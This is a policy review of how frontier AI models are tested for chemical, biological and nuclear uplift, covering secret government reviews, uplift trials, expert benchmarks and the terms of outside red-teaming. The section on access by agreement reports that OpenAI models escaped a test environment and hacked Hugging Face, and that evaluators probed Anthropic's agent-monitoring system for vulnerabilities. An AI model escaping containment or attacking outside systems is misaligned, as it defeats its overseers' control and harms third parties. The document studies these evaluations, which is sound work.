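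This kind of secrecy can also distort competition, because companies that have read the rules can prepare for them, while others may learn of them only when they have a model to release. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right wants the government to publish the framework.

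At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and strong internal controls. The headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* indicates that the commitment is not legally binding. On 9 October Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). This demand is stronger, but a company can meet it without letting anyone test a model before release. Government testing for weapons risks in the United States therefore remains voluntary.

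ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the government hired and fired one CAISI director within days in April, and that the next resigned after a few months. The government has since renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

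Its independence is now in question as well. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had become involved in supervising the centre, and that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that the centre could soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others told ABC News that being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money, which it could use. Both could happen, and without published results, outsiders would find it hard to tell if the centre had softened its findings.

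### Results the public cannot check

Outsiders can do little with secret results, as a claim about Anthropic's Mythos model shows. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to the head of the NSA. An unnamed official later confirmed that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified systems, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). That is a much weaker claim than Warner's. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so the public cannot tell which account is more accurate.

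There is good reason for much of this secrecy, since a detailed report on which weapons questions a model answers correctly would help people trying to build such weapons. But errors are harder to catch when few people can see the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to spot a mistake. The paper proposes that research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers.

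This would be a real improvement and would not require publishing any secrets. But the centres depend on government contracts, so they would be better placed to correct the NSA's technical errors than to challenge its priorities. The public would also still have to take the centres' word for the results.

Governments can publish some findings about weapons without revealing dangerous details. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that its investigators had developed detailed plans for terrorist attacks with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, despite the safeguards (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). Because the office named the products, the companies are publicly accountable for the result. Congress can learn more from this headline finding than from a test whose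 existence is secret, though the finding does not show how much the chatbots added to what the investigators could have worked out themselves.

### When governments have other interests

A government that tests a model for danger may also want to use it. NIST says CAISI's agreements should help officials understand, among other things, "the state of international AI competition". Trump has also told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An intelligence agency that finds a dangerous capability in a model might therefore see an opportunity as well as a risk, and might not tell the developer everything.

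Disputes over military use can also interrupt testing. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to allow unrestricted military use of its technology. That month Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, according to the Associated Press' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Shortly after the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could prevent military suppliers from working with it. The Department of Energy began reviewing all its contracts with the company, which cast doubt on the NNSA partnership, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. The dispute was over how the military could use Claude, not how well the nuclear testing worked. Cooperation did not end completely, since agencies were testing their systems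 with Mythos by June.

That month the administration also directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply, but said the security concern did not justify the measure. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked the government to lift the directive, arguing that Mythos was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to the Associated Press. Whether or not the directive was justified, it gives other developers a reason to hesitate before volunteering a model for testing, because they would be giving information to a government that may restrict the product.

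Testing by a second country offers some protection, because Britain's institute answers to a different government and has much more money. But the American government can interfere with that too. It had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute before release, and reversed the request only in October, according to a Telegraph report cited by The Straits Times.

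A developer can keep using the safeguards it has built after a partnership ends. Anthropic, for example, could keep running its nuclear classifier without the NNSA's help. But its staff would not know when the list of warning signs had gone out of date, and the people who did know might not be allowed to tell them.

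## Trials that measure help with weapons-related tasks

When Anthropic tested its models with biosecurity experts in 2023, it had to estimate how much more the models helped than an internet search would. Uplift trials measure that difference by comparing people who have access to a model with similar people who do not.

In one trial published in February 2026, novices with AI models did more than three times as well as other novices on biology problems at a computer. In another published that month, novices with AI models were no more likely than others to complete practical work in a laboratory. Both findings are probably sound, despite seeming contradictory, because the trials tested different kinds of work.

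### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first decide whose abilities to measure. Most trials recruit novices, because the main fear is that a model could make up for missing training. But someone with no science education may not be able to use the model's answers, and someone with a degree may not need them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, therefore used biology participants who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field.

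Most of these trials assign people at random to work with or without a model, so that the groups are otherwise similar. The comparison group can normally use the internet, but providing access without AI has become harder because search engines now put AI summaries above their results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial, run by the non-profit Active Site, that used firewalls to block these summaries along with chatbots, email and messaging. Participants could read online forums but not post questions.

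A developer may also want to know how much more its model helps than models people can already get. The trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* tested whether Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a rival model, in planning how to make a biological weapon. A new model could help much more than the internet but no more than its rivals, so a report of "no uplift" means little unless it also states what the model was compared with.

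Scoring is simple when a laboratory instrument can show whether a sample passed. Written plans must be scored by experts, who should not know which group wrote each one. In the Amazon study, at least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism, crime or security scored every plan. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, and this may affect their effort or confidence.

Small groups can easily miss a real effect. Suppose two of ten people succeed without a model and five of ten succeed with one, an increase that would be alarming if it were real. If the model made no difference and the same seven people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would still split them at least this unevenly about 35% of the time. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, chance would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 trials. A trial of 20 people that reports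 "no significant difference" may therefore have been too small to detect a real one.

### How a ratio and a difference can mislead

Researchers can express the same result in several ways, some of which sound much more dramatic than others. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. These invented scores show how much the measures can differ.

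| | Succeed without a model | Succeed with a model | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard task | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Moderate task | 50% | 75% | 25 points | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The model would make people four times as likely to succeed at the hard task and one and a half times as likely at the moderate one. Among 1,000 people, however, it would produce only 30 extra successes on the hard task (from 10 to 40), compared with 250 on the moderate task (from 500 to 750). A headline that gave only the ratios would leave out this difference. For weapons, the 30 extra successes could still matter more if the hard task were the only thing preventing an attack. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but on the moderate task it is 3, twice the ratio of success rates.

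A higher average score also does not necessarily mean that a model helped anyone produce a workable plan. If a plan needs 90 points out of 100 to work, and plans written without a model earn 20 while plans written with one earn 40, the model has doubled the score but neither group has produced a usable plan.

### The first trials, in 2024

Two trials published in 2024 found no significant uplift, and for a time they were the main published evidence of this kind. RAND, an American research organisation, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. According to Gupta and colleagues, the plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). This means that if the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least this large 64% of the time. But a trial of 15 teams would probably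 have detected only a very large effect.

OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 made their answers about creating biological threats at most slightly more accurate than using the internet alone. The improvement was not statistically significant, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

Both trials are now mainly of historical interest. RAND's trial used models available in summer 2023, and OpenAI's used a model that the company has since replaced several times. The trials cannot show that current chatbots help little more than a search engine does, though people still cite them as evidence for that claim about chatbots.

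### Tests that experts write for models

In 2025, models began to beat specialists on tests that specialists had written. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems that arise in laboratory work with viruses. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a correct answer must identify all the true ones and none of the false ones. A random guess would have a chance of between 1 in 16 and 1 in 1,024 of being right, depending on the number of statements. This strict marking helps explain why expert virologists, who could use any resource except AI and colleagues, averaged only 22%.

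METR (2026), a post by one of the laboratory trial's co-authors, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities. Scores have risen since, and *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's score as 57%.

This test needed experts to write questions hard enough to challenge other virologists and to provide human scores for comparison. *ABC-Bench* (2026) required similar work to test how well models complete practical tasks using biology software. Its developers collected 175 hours of expert attempts and found that AI agents matched or exceeded the experts. They also checked one task in a real laboratory, which is rare for such tests.

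Testing a model's knowledge is cheaper and faster than running a trial with people, but a high score does not show that a beginner could use the knowledge. Hong and colleagues point out that specialists write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. These tests were more useful when models did badly, because a model that failed virology questions was unlikely to teach anyone virology. METR argues that the tests are no longer enough to rule out a serious risk now that models outscore experts on them.

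Developers began to act on this uncertainty in 2025. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 included a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic could not rule out that this help, or uplift, was large enough to require stricter safeguards, so it released the model with them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) call the uplift in that trial notable, but criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants.

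OpenAI took a similar approach. In June 2025 its head of safety systems said he expected some successors to o3 to reach the company's "High" risk level for biology, meaning they could give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm (Fortune, 2025). The next month OpenAI assigned that level to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks, while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could provide such help. Caution was sensible in both cases. When a small trial hints at a serious danger, waiting for a larger one may mean adding safeguards too late, which is worse than inconveniencing some biologists with unnecessary ones.

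### Novices at a computer

The trial by Zhang and colleagues is the clearest evidence of uplift on tasks that people can do entirely at a computer. Ten people without science backgrounds answered questions from several biology tests over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with or without AI. Participants with AI could use several leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some had up to 13 hours for a task.

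Novices were right about 5% of the time without AI and just over 17% of the time with it, a gain of about 12 percentage points that amounts to being about three and a half times as accurate. The headline figure, "4.16× more accurate", is an odds ratio. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats it as if it were a ratio of accuracies. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. Starting from 5% accuracy, that corresponds to between about 12% and 27% with AI, a substantial gain even at the low end.

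On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while the experts scored 22%. With AI, the novices beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their scores may not reflect their best work. Only ten people supplied the novices' answers on the knowledge tests, so the results may not apply to a wider range of people.

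The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On one molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49% and the novices who used them scored 25%. The novices seem to have ignored good advice or failed to ask for it. If so, uplift could grow as people learn to use the models better, even if the models themselves don't improve.

AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets of tasks, where the novices received a key research paper at the start. Those without AI scored 58% and those with it scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the need to search for the right source, a task models do well. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to help, so this result is weaker evidence than the others.

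Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. Some of these participants may have met a refusal, reworded the question and not mentioned it, so the figure does not show that the models almost never refused. It is still a poor result for the safeguards of the time.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether such knowledge helps people with practical work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. About half could use only the internet, while the others could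 also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI having cut the success rate by about three-quarters or having more than doubled it.

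The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, a gap that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, also notes this weakness.

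AI may have helped somewhat on other measures. On the easiest core task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 stages across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those stages, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group got that far. A statistical model combining the results estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

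Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap on the easiest core task was larger (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. This result also calls for caution because, although random assignment made the original groups comparable, people may have dropped out of the two groups for different reasons.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those in the AI group believed less strongly that AI was helping them in the eighth week than in the second. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although a photograph might have revealed a mistake in their work. But people who used AI more did not do noticeably better on the easiest core task, so more use alone might not have improved the results.

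### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Many people took the laboratory result as evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire by doing a job. A model can describe a delicate procedure, but it can't give someone the manual skill to carry it out. If lack of that skill was the obstacle, better models might not help much.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, found that choosing materials was another obstacle. In one of the core tasks, participants first had to select the right materials from a list on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the practical stage. Notebooks from the trial showed that many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and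 then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with a combination that could have worked.

The success rate at the practical stage was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than 12 out of 56, or 21%. People who chose the right materials may also have been more careful in general, so the others might not have done as well even if someone had corrected their choices. Still, the analysis shows that wrong advice was part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, so a repeat of the trial could well show more uplift.

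*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written by SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, argues that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of experience is not a reliable defence. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives this argument some support. They had expected the easiest core task to be difficult, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. However, about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks in eight weeks, even though someone else had built and stocked the laboratory.

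### Experts' predictions of the result

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the laboratory results before they were known. The median forecast was that 12% of trial participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it.

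The virologists' median forecasts of 30% and 40% were the furthest from the result, and the superforecasters' medians of 8% and 16% were the closest. With only 17 virologists, chance could explain the differences between the groups. But people who have done a task for years may well have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner.

Trials that use written plans often ask specialists to estimate whether a novice's plan would work. If the specialists underestimate practical difficulties, they will rate plans too highly in both groups. The comparison between the groups may still be fair, but the ratings would be a poor guide to how many plans would succeed.

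The results also lowered forecasters' median estimate of the chance that people would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a reasonable response to one inconclusive trial of models that were soon out of date. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a later trial found success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it.

### What developers report about newer models

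Developers' own trials now show larger gains. In a virology trial described in *Section 2*, people without a model scored an average of 0.27. The highest average was 0.68, for Claude Mythos Preview used as an agent that can carry out a series of steps by itself. Participants with Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. An attempt with four critical failures would presumably not work, so the higher scores do not show that anyone in the trial could have made a weapon.

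Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon", according to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new weapon. The company treats its recent leading models as having passed CB-1 but not CB-2.

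Anthropic was least certain in June 2026, when it decided that Mythos 5 had not reached the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By September, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as below CB-2 because it shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit how well the model can stand in for scarce experts.

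This conclusion depends heavily on expert judgement. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that most of Anthropic's case rested on red teaming by experts and non-experts, in which the model fell short on strategic judgement, original ideas and reliable technical guidance. It is much harder to score the originality of a scientific idea than to score whether a sample passed a laboratory test. Reasonable specialists could disagree about an idea's originality, and their judgement could decide how a company releases its model.

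OpenAI's position has not changed as much. In August 2026 it was still treating new versions of GPT-5.6 as "High" in biology and chemistry. SecureBio, an outside tester, had reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the original version of GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed every model SecureBio had tested before on three of four knowledge tests. SecureBio's scientists also manually questioned a version without safeguards.

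The small trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November, is much less informative. Experts compared novices' plans with a list of 14 things that a workable plan should contain. Reflection found no statistically significant difference between Beam and Kimi K3, and one participant's unusual result had a large influence. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the comparison can't show this because both models could be equally helpful and dangerous. Reflection is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models, which should provide better evidence.

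### Amazon's thresholds, set in advance

The framework that Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026 requires researchers to define a serious result before they start a trial. This is meant to prevent anyone from seeing the results and then deciding that they are not serious enough to matter. Researchers must also state who counts as a non-expert and which parts of an attack the trial covers.

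The researchers applied the framework to a model that had not yet been released. More than 2,000 people registered, and the researchers selected 527 to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Some worked for a day with only the internet, while others had the model from the start. Another group worked without the model on the first day and then used it on the second to improve their plans.

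The model counted as providing material uplift only if it produced a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scoring range, both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. Only the radiological scenario met this standard. Amazon then trained the model on examples aimed at the problem and updated its filters. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

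This is a good example of a trial changing a product, and fixing the thresholds in advance makes the result more credible. But the group that revised its plans had an extra day, while the group without the model stopped after one day, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the additional time. Requiring an improvement in new plans as well gives some protection against this, but a comparison group with a second day would have been better.

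The 10% rule can also hide large relative gains when success is rare. A model that raised the average chance of success from 3% to 12% would quadruple it but still fall one percentage point short of the threshold. This could have affected the biology result, because one of the experts' average estimates of the chance of delivering the weapon was only 7% for plans written or revised with the model. On that measure, the model could not have met the threshold even if every plan written without it had no chance of success. The scores for technical accuracy and completeness had more room to rise, so they still give some support to the finding of no material uplift in biology.

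The study also shows that expert-quality answers do not always lead to better plans. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases, but the chemical plans did not improve technically. The participants may have failed to use the advice, or the internet may already have given them what they needed.

The 67 experts sometimes disagreed. The researchers called in another expert when two scores differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale, or when two probability estimates differed by at least 30 percentage points. One expert could therefore give a plan a 10% chance of success and another 35% without anyone reviewing the disagreement. Averaging the ratings makes the result steadier but cannot show which expert was right, because nobody can ethically test the plan.

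### Which attacker a trial represents

A trial can produce clear results about the wrong kind of attacker. In his master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), James Zhang argues that evaluators often leave their assumptions about the attacker vague. He proposes that they specify six attributes before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

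The attackers imagined in the trials differ widely on the items in his list. The Amazon study described a lone attacker with $7,500 for its chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, and a smuggler with $75,000 for the nuclear one. In the laboratory trial, participants had little experience and only eight weeks, but they had free use of a well-equipped laboratory that a real novice would struggle to get. Neither trial can show what a trained team with several years and a large budget could do.

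This gap is becoming more important. Zhang points out that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Even a large trial with undergraduates would not show whether the model could help such programs.

His proposal is most useful for developers of open-weight models, who cannot withdraw a model after release. But it would not show them which attackers are most likely, and they could not test every combination of attributes. Even with only three levels for each of the six attributes, there would be 729 profiles. Developers would still have to choose a few, and someone who knows how terrorist groups or weapons programmes work would probably choose better than an engineer.

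### Why the results disagree

Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. A person answering questions at a computer can copy a model's answer, while a person in a laboratory has to follow the model's instructions correctly and notice when something goes wrong. Written plans fall between the two, because they require a person to combine many pieces of information but do not show whether that person could carry out the work.

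The laboratory trial is the most realistic of these tests in one respect, but it did not reproduce the whole process. Hong and colleagues simplified some of the work, supplied the materials and kept the tasks separate, so participants did not have to combine them into one continuous project. This made success easier than it would be in reality, but participants also could not study at home or ask a friend for help, which made it harder. It is therefore hard to say whether the trial overstated or understated what a determined novice could do.

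*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience changed how much AI helped, but they checked this on only one task and everyone in the trial was fairly inexperienced. There is still little public evidence about trained users. METR warns that trials with trained users will be harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

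Later trials have made the 2024 findings that AI had no effect on work at a computer out of date. Models from 2025 gave novices a large advantage on biology questions, and scores in Anthropic's more recent trial were much higher with AI than without it. The Amazon study is a partial exception. It found no material uplift for biological plans in 2026, but it tested a different model and set a demanding standard. The RAND and OpenAI results no longer support the claim that AI adds nothing to an internet search.

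The laboratory finding has not been overturned in the same way, and it remains the best public evidence on practical work by novices. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and even with those it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Repeating it with current models would be more useful than arguing further about the original.

Such a trial is affordable for a large AI company. The first one cost $1.9 million, according to METR, which considers a shortage of people able to run these studies a bigger obstacle than money. That trial also took a team of four more than a year, during which developers released four new leading models. METR suggests running trials about twice a year and using faster tests in between. This would work reasonably well for models that companies keep on their own servers, because the companies can strengthen the safeguards if a trial finds a problem.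 The findings would come too late for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

After learning the first trial's results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They made those predictions before the November analysis showed how often the older models' advice had been wrong.

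## Who controls outside testing and what gets published

Outside experts test AI models under three main arrangements. A developer hires them, a developer signs an agreement giving a government institute or research group access, or researchers test a public product without asking permission. The arrangement largely determines who chooses the questions, who pays, who may publish and who can end the work.

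| | Experts the developer hires | Bodies with agreed access | Uninvited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the questions | Usually the developer at first, with changes from the experts | Mostly the testers, within the limits of the agreement | The researchers |
| Who pays | The developer | Taxpayers for government institutes, and various funders for other groups | Charities, universities, news outlets or the researchers themselves |
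| Who may publish | The experts, if the developer approves | Depends on the agreement and on secrecy laws | The researchers |
| Who can stop the work | The developer | Either side | The company, by closing accounts or suing |

Some testing falls between these columns. SecureBio, for example, depended on OpenAI for access to GPT-6.2 Astra but kept control of its own methods.

### What hired experts may publish

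OpenAI has published more of its terms than most developers. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay all outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and that some decline. The payment never depends on the results. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though assessors may still hope OpenAI will hire them again.

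Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI says it checks their drafts for confidential information and factual errors. In one contract excerpt, confidential information includes the assessor's own work, the terms of the contract and any output from an unreleased version of a model. Experts often test versions that are never released, and under that contract they would need OpenAI's written permission to publish those results even after the finished model went on sale. Another excerpt is less restrictive, letting researchers publish non-commercial work on public versions without approval and ending most confidentiality obligations after two years.

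OpenAI sometimes allows outside testers to publish unflattering results. SecureBio reported that one version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its filters off, refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about synthetic DNA. If SecureBio worked under similar terms, OpenAI must have approved that report. But it is easier for a company to approve a report about a fault it has already fixed. Outsiders cannot tell how many reports OpenAI has blocked or changed, though OpenAI could publish those numbers.

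When OpenAI asks a group for an independent evaluation, the group uses its own methods. Subject experts who try out a model for OpenAI bring their own scenarios but give their views through a structured survey. For gpt-oss, an open-weight model, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods because few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiments. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. More developers should publish this information, because otherwise a company can take credit for consulting experts whose advice it ignored.

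OpenAI also decides whether outside testing happens. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company's safety framework a score of 25% for having third parties replicate its evaluations. Under the framework, OpenAI commits to outside evaluation only if it decides that a model needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The company also chooses which members of its Red Teaming Network work on each project, and some take part for as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. A system card could therefore list many experts who did very little testing.

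### Access by agreement

Government institutes do not depend on a developer's fees, but they need its cooperation, and secrecy may prevent them from publishing what they find about weapons. Independent research groups have recently begun to get deeper access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an embedded assessment. Evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee.

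In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine relevant infrastructure data. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting more of these assessments.

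Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would give evaluators much more control. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would see each report first and could remove a narrow range of sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. Under a contract that requires written approval, by contrast, a developer can block a whole report by never replying. The proposed terms would also require a developer to explain why it refused a request for access.

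Developers have legitimate worries about this much access, including the loss of trade secrets and the legal consequences of what evaluators might find. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them and making them wait before working for a competitor. Their proposals concern how companies use AI internally, which has little to do with elections or child protection, but the same publication terms would suit a charity that tests a chatbot before release.

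### Testing without an invitation

Researchers who test models without a developer's invitation have the most freedom to choose their questions and publish their findings. The AI Democracy Projects, for instance, did not need any developer's approval to report that half of the models' answers to election questions were wrong. But these researchers usually cannot test a model before its release or without its safeguards, and a company can close their accounts.

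*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI from early 2024. The terms of service for popular AI systems banned much of what safety researchers need to do, such as deliberately bypassing safeguards. Companies wrote these rules to stop misuse, but the rules also let them close a researcher's account or sue. Some companies had safe harbours, but these mainly covered traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

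Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public interest research. Midjourney did so most often. It repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, an artist who had reported a "visual plagiarism problem" in its image generator. The lost subscriptions could add up to hundreds of dollars.

The study found that the terms deterred good-faith research and could push researchers towards less important risks. Much of the research concentrated on OpenAI's models, which were popular and loosely policed, and on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run on their own computers without risking an account. Anyone could read the terms, so the evidence for them is stronger than the evidence for deterrence, which came from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, who were campaigning for change. But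 those discussions left out people who had given up on such research, so they could also understate the problem.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits under hacking and copyright laws. The technical one would protect their accounts from suspension and let them appeal if a company suspended one by mistake. In return, researchers would respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers and take responsibility for any misuse, so that companies could not favour researchers they liked. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour. But a company cannot promise immunity from criminal law, so these measures would not make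 it lawful to test for CSAM.

### What companies have changed since 2024

Some companies responded quickly. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the paper. Anthropic later began paying people who found new, general ways past its safeguards in high-risk areas such as CBRN and cybersecurity, but these rewards would not help someone who showed that a chatbot flirts with children. Cohere allowed stress testing but made no explicit legal promise. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

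The broadest change since then came in January 2026, when HackerOne (2026), a company that runs reward schemes for finding security flaws, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to sue over it, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. They also agree to support researchers if someone else takes legal action over authorised work. These commitments matter because, as HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop, the Justice Department's 2022 policy on security researchers does not necessarily cover all AI research.

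The scheme is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over their own programmes. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company. A short delay is reasonable while engineers fix a dangerous flaw, but it makes less sense when a model gives a wrong voting deadline, because election officials should be able to warn voters immediately.

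Developers can act without waiting for a law or an industry scheme. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that they publish explicit permission to test, set up ways to report many kinds of harm and promise not to retaliate. It opposes blanket immunity, which seems right, since a researcher who steals users' data should not escape responsibility by calling the theft a safety test.

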